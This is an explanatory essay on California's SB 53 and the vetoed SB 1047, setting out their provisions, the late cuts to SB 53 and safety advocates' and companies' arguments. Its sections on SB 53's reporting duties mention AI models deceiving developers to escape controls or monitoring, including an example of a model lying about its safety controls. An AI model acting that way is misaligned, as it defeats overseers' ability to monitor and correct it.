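# AI safety advocates on whether California's SB 53 was too weak after SB 1047

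## What SB 1047 would have required and what SB 53 requires

Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed Senate Bill 1047, a more demanding bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. Both bills address the danger that an advanced model might help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a huge cyberattack or act outside human control. SB 1047 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a disaster. SB 53 requires the largest companies to publish their plans for managing the risk and to follow them.

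People who work on AI safety have argued about whether SB 53 was too weak, which can mean that it is weaker than SB 1047, that it is inadequate to the risks, or that Newsom should not have signed it. Someone can believe the first two and still be glad to have the law. Only the first can be settled by reading the two texts, and hardly anyone disputes that SB 53 is weaker. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes the law as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

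### SB 1047 as passed

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024 and the Senate a day later. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It would also have covered a company that further trained such a model, if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

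SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; and harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill also covered other harms of comparable severity.

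Before training a model, a developer covered by SB 1047 would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to promptly shut down the training run and every copy under its control, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to include a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and state when the developer would shut the model down. It would also have had to be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had complied.

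Under SB 1047, a company would have written its own protocol, as companies do under SB 53, but it could not have decided for itself how much safety was enough. The protocol's protections would have had to meet a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In judging that care, a court could have considered the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, how it compared with the protocols of rivals with similar models, and how rigorously the company investigated the risks. The California Legislature made all these factors "relevant but not conclusive", so a company that followed a poor protocol exactly could still have broken the law.

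SB 1047 would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, and to keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation, even internally. Developers would not have needed an official's approval before release, but they would have had to answer for their decision later.

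SB 1047 would also have imposed several outside checks. From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted audit report. A senior officer would have signed a yearly statement of compliance for the attorney general, who could also have demanded the unredacted protocol and audit report. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved state regulations on audits and on which models the bill covered. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had duties, such as identifying customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

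Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued over any violation and asked a court to order the company to stop. Where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model with a $100 million training run, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought monetary and punitive damages. This liability provision gave injured people no new right to sue for damages, but it left their rights under other laws unchanged.

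### The veto and the working group

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's use of cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He argued that these were a poor guide to danger because a smaller, specialised model might prove just as harmful, and that a law aimed only at the biggest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and put stringent standards on even the basic functions of a large system. He did not reject state regulation altogether, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences.

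In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that regulating uses of AI was the wrong approach. Once a company has carelessly developed a dangerous system, he wrote, nobody can enforce limits on what users do with it, let alone on what the system does.

Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 also fits badly with the law he signed a year later. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test, so a small specialised model escapes it just as it would have escaped SB 1047. The legislature acknowledged in the new law's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation may then be needed. SB 53 targets nearly the same models as SB 1047 but imposes much lighter duties.

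Between the two bills, Newsom asked three scholars for advice on how to regulate the technology: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) took no side on any particular bill. It offered eight principles based on the idea of "trust but verify". It argued that policy should draw on developers' knowledge, because they know more about their models than anyone else, but that other people must be able to check what developers claim.

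Bommasani and colleagues base much of their case for independent checks on history. Tobacco companies confirmed in private that smoking was harmful while paying to create public doubt about it. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that transparency is necessary but that "transparency alone is insufficient", and that independent assessors should test what a company says about its own product. They recommended more disclosure of safety practices and testing, protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside evaluators and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They also defended thresholds based on computing power or number of users as imperfect but necessary, which somewhat weakens Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047.

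This advice barely addresses liability, and none of the eight principles concerns it. In their historical cases, Bommasani and colleagues mostly treat lawsuits as a fallback for societies that lack better rules. They write that litigation over early internet security was reactive and piecemeal, and that the 1998 tobacco settlement, worth an estimated $200 billion or more over its first 25 years, came after decades of damage to public health. A legislator who followed the eight principles would have had good grounds for requiring outside assessment, but little encouragement to revive the attorney general's power to recover damages.

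Bommasani and colleagues wrote in the report that evidence on weapons risks and loss of control had grown even in the three months after their draft. SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, although the evidence for acting was stronger in 2025 than in 2024, when SB 1047 was vetoed.

### SB 53 as signed

The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September 2025, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the Senate gave final approval the next day by 29 votes to 8. Accounts that give a single date of passage may mean either day. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

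The final statute, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), sorts companies into two tiers. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and has some basic duties. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. Those duties concern catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The damage threshold is twice that in SB 1047, and the list of incidents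 has no catch-all clause.

SB 53's central requirement is a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". Each large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with one. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what precautions follow, how it guards unreleased models against theft, whether and how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risks from models it uses internally.

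SB 53 requires a company to write a framework that "describes how" it manages catastrophic risks and to follow it, but the law sets no standard for how strict the framework has to be. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company that promises in its framework to have outside experts test every new model for help with bioweapons would break the law by skipping the test, while a company that made no such promise would not. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The statute does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one.

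This gives companies an incentive to promise less, since promising more exposes them to more penalties. Still, the duty to comply has some force, because the attorney general can now sue companies that ignore their own commitments. Before SB 53, several companies published such frameworks voluntarily, and no California statute specifically penalised them for failing to follow them.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers have to include little more than a way to contact them, the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers may publish the report on the day of release, so it gives the public no time to object beforehand.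 They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the unredacted protocol on request, but SB 53 has no such clause for frameworks.

SB 53 deals more explicitly than SB 1047 with models that a company has not released. Large frontier developers must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. SB 1047 had a stronger rule that would have banned dangerous internal use, but it would not have required comparable regular reports on internal use.

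Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. From 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly anonymised summary of the reports for the governor and the legislature.

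SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, a smaller group than SB 1047 covered. These employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or that it has violated the act. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that protected disclosures contributed to the company punishing them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so anyway.

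SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Some press reports give higher figures, probably from an earlier draft with a $10 million maximum. For a company just over the law's revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and only from large frontier developers. But SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because it penalizes a missing report, a false statement or a broken commitment even when nobody has been harmed. SB 1047 tied developers' penalties for safety violations to actual harm or an imminent threat.

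On the day of the signing, the working group's three leaders said that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Their careful wording seems right, because SB 53 includes a good deal of the disclosure they recommended but much less of the independent verification.

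| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developer must assess the model for critical harm before release and keep repeatable records | No mandated testing; a large frontier developer must do whatever testing its own framework promises |
| Release | Banned if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban in the statute; transparency report due by the day of release |
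| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None required |
| Liability | Attorney general could seek monetary and punitive damages | No new liability for harm; existing law still applies |
| Incident reporting | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To Cal OES within 15 days; to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Employees generally, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
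| Penalties | Up to 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30%, where a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only |

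## What safety advocates said was missing from SB 53

Advocates who thought SB 53 gave up too much compared it with both SB 1047 and the summer 2025 version of SB 53. Wiener never included SB 1047's release ban or liability provisions in the new bill. SB 53 at one point included independent audits, broader whistleblower protection and fines of up to $10 million, but all three were removed in the last weeks before the vote.

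### Testing and release

Suppose a large frontier developer finds that its new model gives expert-level help with making a pathogen. Under SB 1047, releasing the model would have been illegal if the company's safeguards still left an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Under SB 53, the company must summarize the finding in its transparency report and can release the model the same day. The release would break the law only if the company had promised in its own framework to withhold such a model.

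Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* focuses on this gap. The legal analysis grades SB 53 on four of the 37 principles in a checklist for overseeing AI. The law gets 2 out of 5 each for safety, governance and accountability, and 1 for data stewardship, an average of 1.75. The safety score is low because the statute does not define an adequate assessment, require any particular test or forbid the release of a model that fails. The analysis compares SB 53 to financial disclosure rules, which did not prevent the 2008 crash. On this view, disclosure changes what companies do only when someone can also hold them to a standard.

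The argument in the Stanford Law School analysis is more convincing than the scores. The lowest score is for the quality and origin of training data, which a law about catastrophic risk had little reason to cover. The analysis also credits SB 1047 with "defined safety tests", but the bill defined none. Each developer would have chosen its own tests, subject to a duty of reasonable care.

The bill also became weaker as a disclosure law. According to Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*, the July version would have made developers describe their testing "in specific detail" and say how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments. A company could still have released a model despite a catastrophic risk, but it would have had to publish its reasons. The final statute only requires developers to describe their approach and summarize their assessments.

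Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that companies would define their own protocols, publish them and then have to follow them. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, defended this approach in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025), Jason Winshell's investigation of the late amendments for the San Francisco Public Press. Woodside called transparency rules "evidence-generating policy" and argued that, since nobody yet knows what harms AI will do, the state should gather information that can guide later rules.

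That is a reasonable way to handle harms that build gradually, but it works less well for a catastrophe, which may itself be the first clear evidence. Mandated testing would also have generated evidence, since SB 1047 required records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated.

### Liability

When Wiener announced the expanded SB 53 in July 2025, he ended one social media post with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. He meant no new liability. California's Civil Code already makes people liable for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* notes. Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point in defense of the earlier bill in his *Guide to SB 1047*, calling reasonable care "the default standard in common law". Anyone injured by a carelessly released model can sue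 for negligence today, and SB 53 expressly preserves such rights.

SB 1047 would still have helped resolve some hard questions that a negligence case over an AI catastrophe would raise. One is whether a developer owes any duty to strangers whom a criminal attacks with the help of its model. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the developer would have owed one, at least in suits by the attorney general, because the duty of care extended to models that risked "materially enabling" critical harm. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions back to that model, which would have made it easier to prove who caused the damage.

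SB 1047 would have voided contracts in which a developer shifted its liability under the act to customers. It would also have required courts to disregard corporate structures that companies set up to avoid paying. The attorney general could have sought a court order before anyone was hurt, whereas a negligence suit for damages has to wait for an injury.

Without SB 1047, judges will have to work out most of this case by case, but one point is settled. Since January 2026, another California law, AB 316, has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, as EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* explains. SB 53 may also help injured people a little, because a published framework is evidence of what a company knew and promised. The statute's opening findings state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking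 due care", but they create no duty.

The Stanford Law School analysis also objects that injured people cannot sue under SB 53 itself, but they could not have sued under SB 1047 either.

### The deleted audits

The July version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2030, to check whether they were following their own safety protocols. The privacy committee added this clause in mid-July. Bennett, the committee's analyst, said the delay would give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* linked the audits to the "trust but verify" principle of Newsom's working group.

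The audit requirement lasted about six weeks. On 29 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills go to the floor, weakened SB 53 by amendment and sent it on. By 1 September Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, was complaining that the audits had been removed. So the committee probably removed them, before the larger round of cuts on 5 September. The San Francisco Public Press reports that no one in the Capitol has taken credit for the late edits.

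Brundage was responding to a letter in which OpenAI urged Newsom to treat a company as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He thought it absurd to present SB 53 as a heavy burden. In posts that Mowshowitz reprinted in *OpenAI #14*, Brundage wrote that the bill was "not that strict to begin with". He pointed out that it had originally delayed outside verification until 2030 and now did not require any. Mowshowitz, who called SB 53 a compromise that had been "compromised further", added that the audits were the only substantive expense the bill would have imposed.

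The audit clause removed from SB 53 was modest. Auditors would have checked only whether a company followed its own protocol, so a company with a lax protocol could have passed easily. Under SB 1047, auditors would have checked whether a developer met all its safety duties, including the duty to take reasonable care.

Even a modest audit would have helped the attorney general find out when a company has broken its framework. The company writes its own transparency report, and SB 53 gives no outsider a right to see what it redacts. Without auditors, the state depends heavily on employees who are willing to speak up.

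Adam Billen of Encode, another sponsor, defended the final amendments at a hearing that CalMatters transcribed. He said they came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and others to address "good faith concerns", and that they added transparency duties for smaller developers. He was talking about the package as a whole, and those additions do not replace an audit. A better defence is that no audit was due before 2030, so a later legislature can restore the requirement before the first one would have been due. If dangerous models arrive before then, the original clause would have come too late anyway.

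### Stolen models

The July draft of SB 53 would have required developers to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. The final law requires a report only if the access or theft results in death or bodily injury. SB 1047 would have required a report whenever a theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

Woodside told the San Francisco Public Press that theft matters even before anyone is hurt, because a thief with full control of the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Under the final rule, the state may not hear of a stolen model until someone has used it in an attack. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, called theft of the weights a "huge red flag" and criticized California for leaving the loophole open.

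Of the late cuts, the one to theft reporting seems to me the least defensible, since a report takes little effort and is useful mainly while there is still time to act. SB 53 does keep one kind of early warning, requiring developers to report a model that deceives them outside a test to escape their controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

### Whistleblowers

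Winshell's second investigation, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), reports that early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Between 2 and 5 September, legislators replaced dozens of lines, so the final law protects only a narrow group of safety employees. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's office who was involved in the changes, a spokesperson said the office was unable to answer.

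Some early supporters were unhappy with the result. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, told the newspaper that the narrowing threatened transparency and accountability. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local oversight group, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show a risk was large enough to count. Sunny Gandhi of Encode replied that the sponsors had sought a balance. AI companies feared that broad protection would let insiders expose trade secrets or use the law unfairly against them.

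The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls the bill a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047 but notes in its favour that California's general whistleblower law already protects all employees who report a violation of any law. That protection extends to reports that a company has violated the new duties SB 53 created. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), confirms this by preserving the right of employees outside the narrow group to report violations of the act.

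Whistleblower protection depends on a person's job and what they want to report. An engineer with no safety role who learns that the company skipped a bioweapons test promised in its framework can report it to the attorney general, and the company cannot legally punish her. If the company ran every promised test but she still believes the model is dangerous, she is not protected for reporting that, because no one has broken a law. A colleague on the safety team would be protected if the danger met the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A contractor hired to probe the model for weaknesses is not protected in either case.

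Winshell went too far in claiming that the law generally protects employees only after harm has occurred. An employee in the narrow group the law covers needs only a reasonable belief that a catastrophic danger exists. The San Francisco Public Press article seems to have confused the definition of a critical safety incident, which helps determine who is covered, with the list of things a covered employee may report.

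The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* offers better grounds for criticism. It is unclear exactly who is protected. The group could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and a court may have to decide. The threshold for protection is also very high. A covered employee who foresees 49 deaths has no protection for warning the government unless the company is also breaking a law, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers a danger of significant harm to even one person. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though the employee can also sue.

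Excluding contractors seems the most serious loss, because AI companies often use them for safety testing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in September that the amendment left outside testers and auditors without these protections. California's general law does not cover contractors either, so the Center for AI Safety's reply does not apply to them. Other critics thought SB 53 already did too much. *More on SB 53* argues that existing protections were significant and that the new ones have "serious side-effects".

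### Penalties

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that can face it, and 0.01 percent for a company with $10 billion in revenue. If the computing power for a model cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation and up to $300 million for a later one.

SB 1047's larger penalties would have applied less often, however, because they required actual harm or an imminent threat. Suppose the developer of this billion-dollar model skips a test it had promised to run. If there is no harm or imminent threat, SB 1047 would have imposed no penalty, though the attorney general could have asked a court to order the company to comply. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million. If skipping the test leads to an attack that kills a hundred people, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of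 up to $100 million plus damages, while SB 53 still caps the fine for that violation at $1 million.

SB 53 is therefore much weaker than SB 1047 on disasters. But Winshell misdescribes the penalty in the first article by dividing the $1 million fine by 50 victims to get $20,000 per life. The fine is for failing to publish, report truthfully or follow a framework, and the victims' families could still sue for negligence.

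Although Tsalidis criticized the theft rule, she defended having even a low fine. She told the San Francisco Public Press that technology companies are "very transactional" and would have no reason to comply without any financial penalty. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that $1 million was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. But a company that would lose far more than $1 million by delaying a release could decide that violating its framework is worth the fine. Harm to its reputation might deter it more than the fine would.

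SB 53's weaker terms also influenced New York's RAISE Act, a similar law. The act originally banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and set fines of $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. In a third investigation, the San Francisco Public Press found that Governor Kathy Hochul had insisted on California's approach. In January 2026 the law's sponsors introduced an amendment that removed the ban, cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and copied large parts of SB 53 almost word for word.

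### Who opposed the bill

No AI safety group is listed as an opponent of SB 53 in the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The registered opponents are all business groups, while the supporters include the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Policy, Redwood Research and the Midas Project. PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign for much stricter limits on AI development, are on neither list.

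Oddly, the objection on record that the bill covered too little came from trade groups. In a letter, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that small companies can also build dangerous models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and that SB 53 should not exempt them because of their size. They also asked for lighter penalties and objected to the whistleblower rules, so the letter is hard to read as a plea for a stronger law.

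The list of supporters probably makes the final text look more popular than it was. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments, and the list still includes the Signals Network and Oakland Privacy. Rosenberg gave one of the harshest assessments of any supporter, saying SB 53 would be "nowhere near good enough" if it turned out to be the only AI safety law California ever signed. That criticism did not amount to saying that Newsom should have vetoed the bill.

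## Why many who called it weaker still supported it

By mid-September 2025, Newsom could either sign the version of SB 53 on his desk or leave California without a law on frontier models. SB 1047 and the July draft of SB 53 were no longer options, so most of the advocates who had called SB 53 weak wanted him to sign it.

### Zvi Mowshowitz on the two bills

Mowshowitz defended both bills, and his support for SB 53 follows fairly directly from what he liked about SB 1047. In his guide to SB 1047, he called the bill "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". He thought its main addition to existing law was transparency. Developers would have to write a safety plan, publish it, follow it and disclose their test results. Outsiders could then spot a careless company and put pressure on it, and in a dire case the attorney general could go to court. He argued that after a catastrophe,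 a negligent developer would probably lose even under existing law, and that SB 1047 would mainly have given the court a written plan to judge the company against.

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Mowshowitz called it "centrally a transparency bill" and said he did not believe Newsom had vetoed it for covering too few models. He thought Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a more comprehensive bill. If he was right, Wiener could only get Newsom's signature on a bill that required less.

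Wiener did ask for less. Mowshowitz described SB 53 as "already very much a compromise bill", which legislators had compromised further by raising the threshold for large companies and deleting the audits. He wrongly wrote that the bill covered only companies that spent at least $500 million on training compute. The law's $500 million threshold is for annual revenue, and its compute threshold is 10^26 operations, which Mowshowitz had expected to cost less than $100 million by 2027. His mistake makes the law look narrower than it is. A company with $2 billion in revenue that spends $150 million on a training run of more than 10^26 operations would be exempt under his description, but it has the full set of duties under the statute.

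After the legislature passed the bill, Mowshowitz "strongly" urged Newsom to sign it in *AI #134*. He did not argue for it at length, but he noted that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had called it highly reasonable, and that Meta, without endorsing it, had called it a step towards balanced regulation. A bill that Meta accepts is probably not very demanding. But heavy industry lobbying had preceded the veto of SB 1047, and this time the industry was divided.

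### What was the core of SB 1047?

How much SB 53 gave up depends on what SB 1047 was mainly for. According to Mowshowitz, SB 53 kept the core of SB 1047. Other supporters described SB 1047 in similar terms in 2024. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that the bill "does remarkably little", and a participant in the forum discussion *What is SB 1047 for?* thought the strongest case for it was as a transparency bill. They were answering opponents who said SB 1047 would wreck the industry, so they had a reason to make it sound mild.

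The Center for AI Safety's summary points instead to SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. So does the Stanford Law School analysis, which treats the ban as a performance standard and SB 53 as only a disclosure law. If they are right, SB 53 kept the disclosure requirements but dropped the ban they were meant to support.

The text of SB 1047 partly supports each side. Most of its clauses are about writing, publishing, checking and reporting, but it also set a standard for the protections themselves. Mowshowitz joked that a protocol in which Meta laughed at safety, and promised to go on laughing, would meet the bill's definition of a protocol. It would have failed the next section, which required protections good enough to satisfy the duty of reasonable care. SB 53 has no such section. The joke protocol would still fail under SB 53, because a company has to describe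 its approach to each of ten topics, but a framework that seriously described a lax approach would pass.

However, the release ban had limited force of its own. Without harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could only have asked for a court order, and he would have needed the protocol, the test records and the audit to learn that a company was about to release something dangerous. The bill had also moved closer to Mowshowitz's description by the end. In August 2024 legislators, largely following Anthropic's suggestions, relaxed the standard from "reasonable assurance" to reasonable care, dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and limited the penalties.

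Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* summarizes SB 1047 as a duty to take "reasonable care in creating and following" a safety protocol. That seems the most accurate short description, because it includes both the protocol and the standard it had to meet. SB 53 kept the duty to create and follow a protocol but dropped the reasonable care standard.

SB 53 does less than SB 1047 even on transparency. Mowshowitz listed yearly audits and test results that outsiders could replicate among the public's gains from SB 1047, and SB 53 guarantees neither. He also attacked the veto because he wanted the state to make companies develop the most capable models safely, and a company can comply with SB 53 without doing that.

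### What the sponsors expected to gain

Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. Their case started from how little law applied to AI companies, so little that even a weak law would be a large change. In *What They Are Saying*, a collection of supporters' statements from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell complained that these companies face "fewer legal requirements" than sandwich shops.

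The sponsors wanted first of all to make voluntary promises binding. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to test their models and follow safety protocols, but a company in a hurry could quietly drop its promise. Under SB 53, a company can still drop a promise, but it has to do so publicly, and the promise is enforceable until then.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a large developer's tests show that a model helps novices make a pathogen, but the company announces that the model does not. Before SB 53, critics who found out could embarrass the company. Now the attorney general can sue it, even if nobody has been hurt.

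The third benefit was information. Wiener's office pointed out that European Union rules make companies disclose their safety plans privately to a regulator, while SB 53 requires less detail but makes it public. The office also called the duty to report dangerous deception by a model a world first. It gave the example of a developer that, during routine testing, catches its model lying about how well its safety controls work. The law exempts tests designed to provoke deception.

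Some of the support had little to do with catastrophic risk. SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups and researchers, and Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) presents this as a way to reduce Amazon, Google and Microsoft's control over computing power. Teri Olle, who directs the group's California branch, said the state could now hold developers "accountable to the public interest". That overstates the law, which lets the state hold developers to its disclosure rules and to their own promises. Those promises serve the public interest only if they are good ones.

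Anthropic, a developer that SB 53 would regulate, endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025. Anthropic (2025) said the law would formalize practices that it and many rivals already followed, and warned that without it, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety programs. The sponsors made much the same argument, but Anthropic also stood to benefit commercially, since the law would cost it little and stop competitors from saving money by doing less on safety.

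Anthropic praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That phrase overstates what SB 1047 prescribed, since developers would have chosen their own tests. Anthropic did want SB 53 to go further. It asked for more detail about tests and safeguards and for regulators who could update the rules, but not for audits or liability.

The difference between Anthropic and the advocates was clearer a year later. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) reported wide criticism from safety advocates and argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

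### OpenAI's letter

On 11 August 2025, while the audit clause was still in the bill, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Lehane wanted the EU's code of practice or a federal safety agreement to count as compliance with California's rules. He argued that duplicate rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones ignored them, and that federal agencies, unlike a state, can run tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise.

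The second argument has some merit, since SB 53's lack of any testing requirement is a real weakness. But Lehane's proposal would have exempted a company from all of the state's requirements if it made just one of the two commitments, rather than adding federal testing to those requirements. The same letter said that OpenAI had announced its intention to sign the EU code and had committed to evaluations with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so under the proposal OpenAI would have been more or less exempt before the law took effect.

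OpenAI's letter led critics of the bill's weakness to defend it. Miles Brundage called the letter "misleading garbage" in the same thread where he complained that SB 53 was not that strict. He pointed out that the bill was stronger than the EU code on public disclosure, and that neither resembled a voluntary agreement to run some tests with a friendly agency. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's request came close to asking for no AI safety rules in California at all. Both still thought the bill was weak, and they argued that this made OpenAI's complaints about the burden look silly.

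After SB 53 was signed, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during the debate over the bill with a subpoena from OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces the subpoena, which demanded, among much else, all documents and communications about the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the subpoena was a routine step in the company's litigation with Elon Musk, whose side Encode had supported in a court filing. He added that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only offered comments on harmonizing it with other standards. Lehane's letter never asked for a veto, but the exemption would have had nearly the same effect for OpenAI.

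Lehane later said that OpenAI had worked to improve the bill and that the final version offered a clearer path to aligning with federal standards. OpenAI got a small part of what it wanted, because Cal OES may accept compliance with a suitable federal incident-reporting standard in place of reports to the state. The frameworks and transparency reports have no such exemption.

### Was it a first step?

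Supporters often said that later laws could build on SB 53. By December 2026 there were several, and some go well beyond it. It is harder to establish whether SB 53 helped bring them about.

New York's RAISE Act is poor evidence that SB 53 inspired other states' laws. Stateline's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) shows that the two bills were pending at the same time. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had earlier grouped them with a Michigan bill as part of a shift from liability to transparency, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047. So SB 53 did not inspire the RAISE Act, but it helped weaken it, since Governor Hochul insisted on California's approach. Without SB 53 she might have signed something stronger or vetoed the bill. This effect on the RAISE Act is the best reason to doubt that a weak law was harmless, and the sponsors did not address it in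 their case for SB 53.

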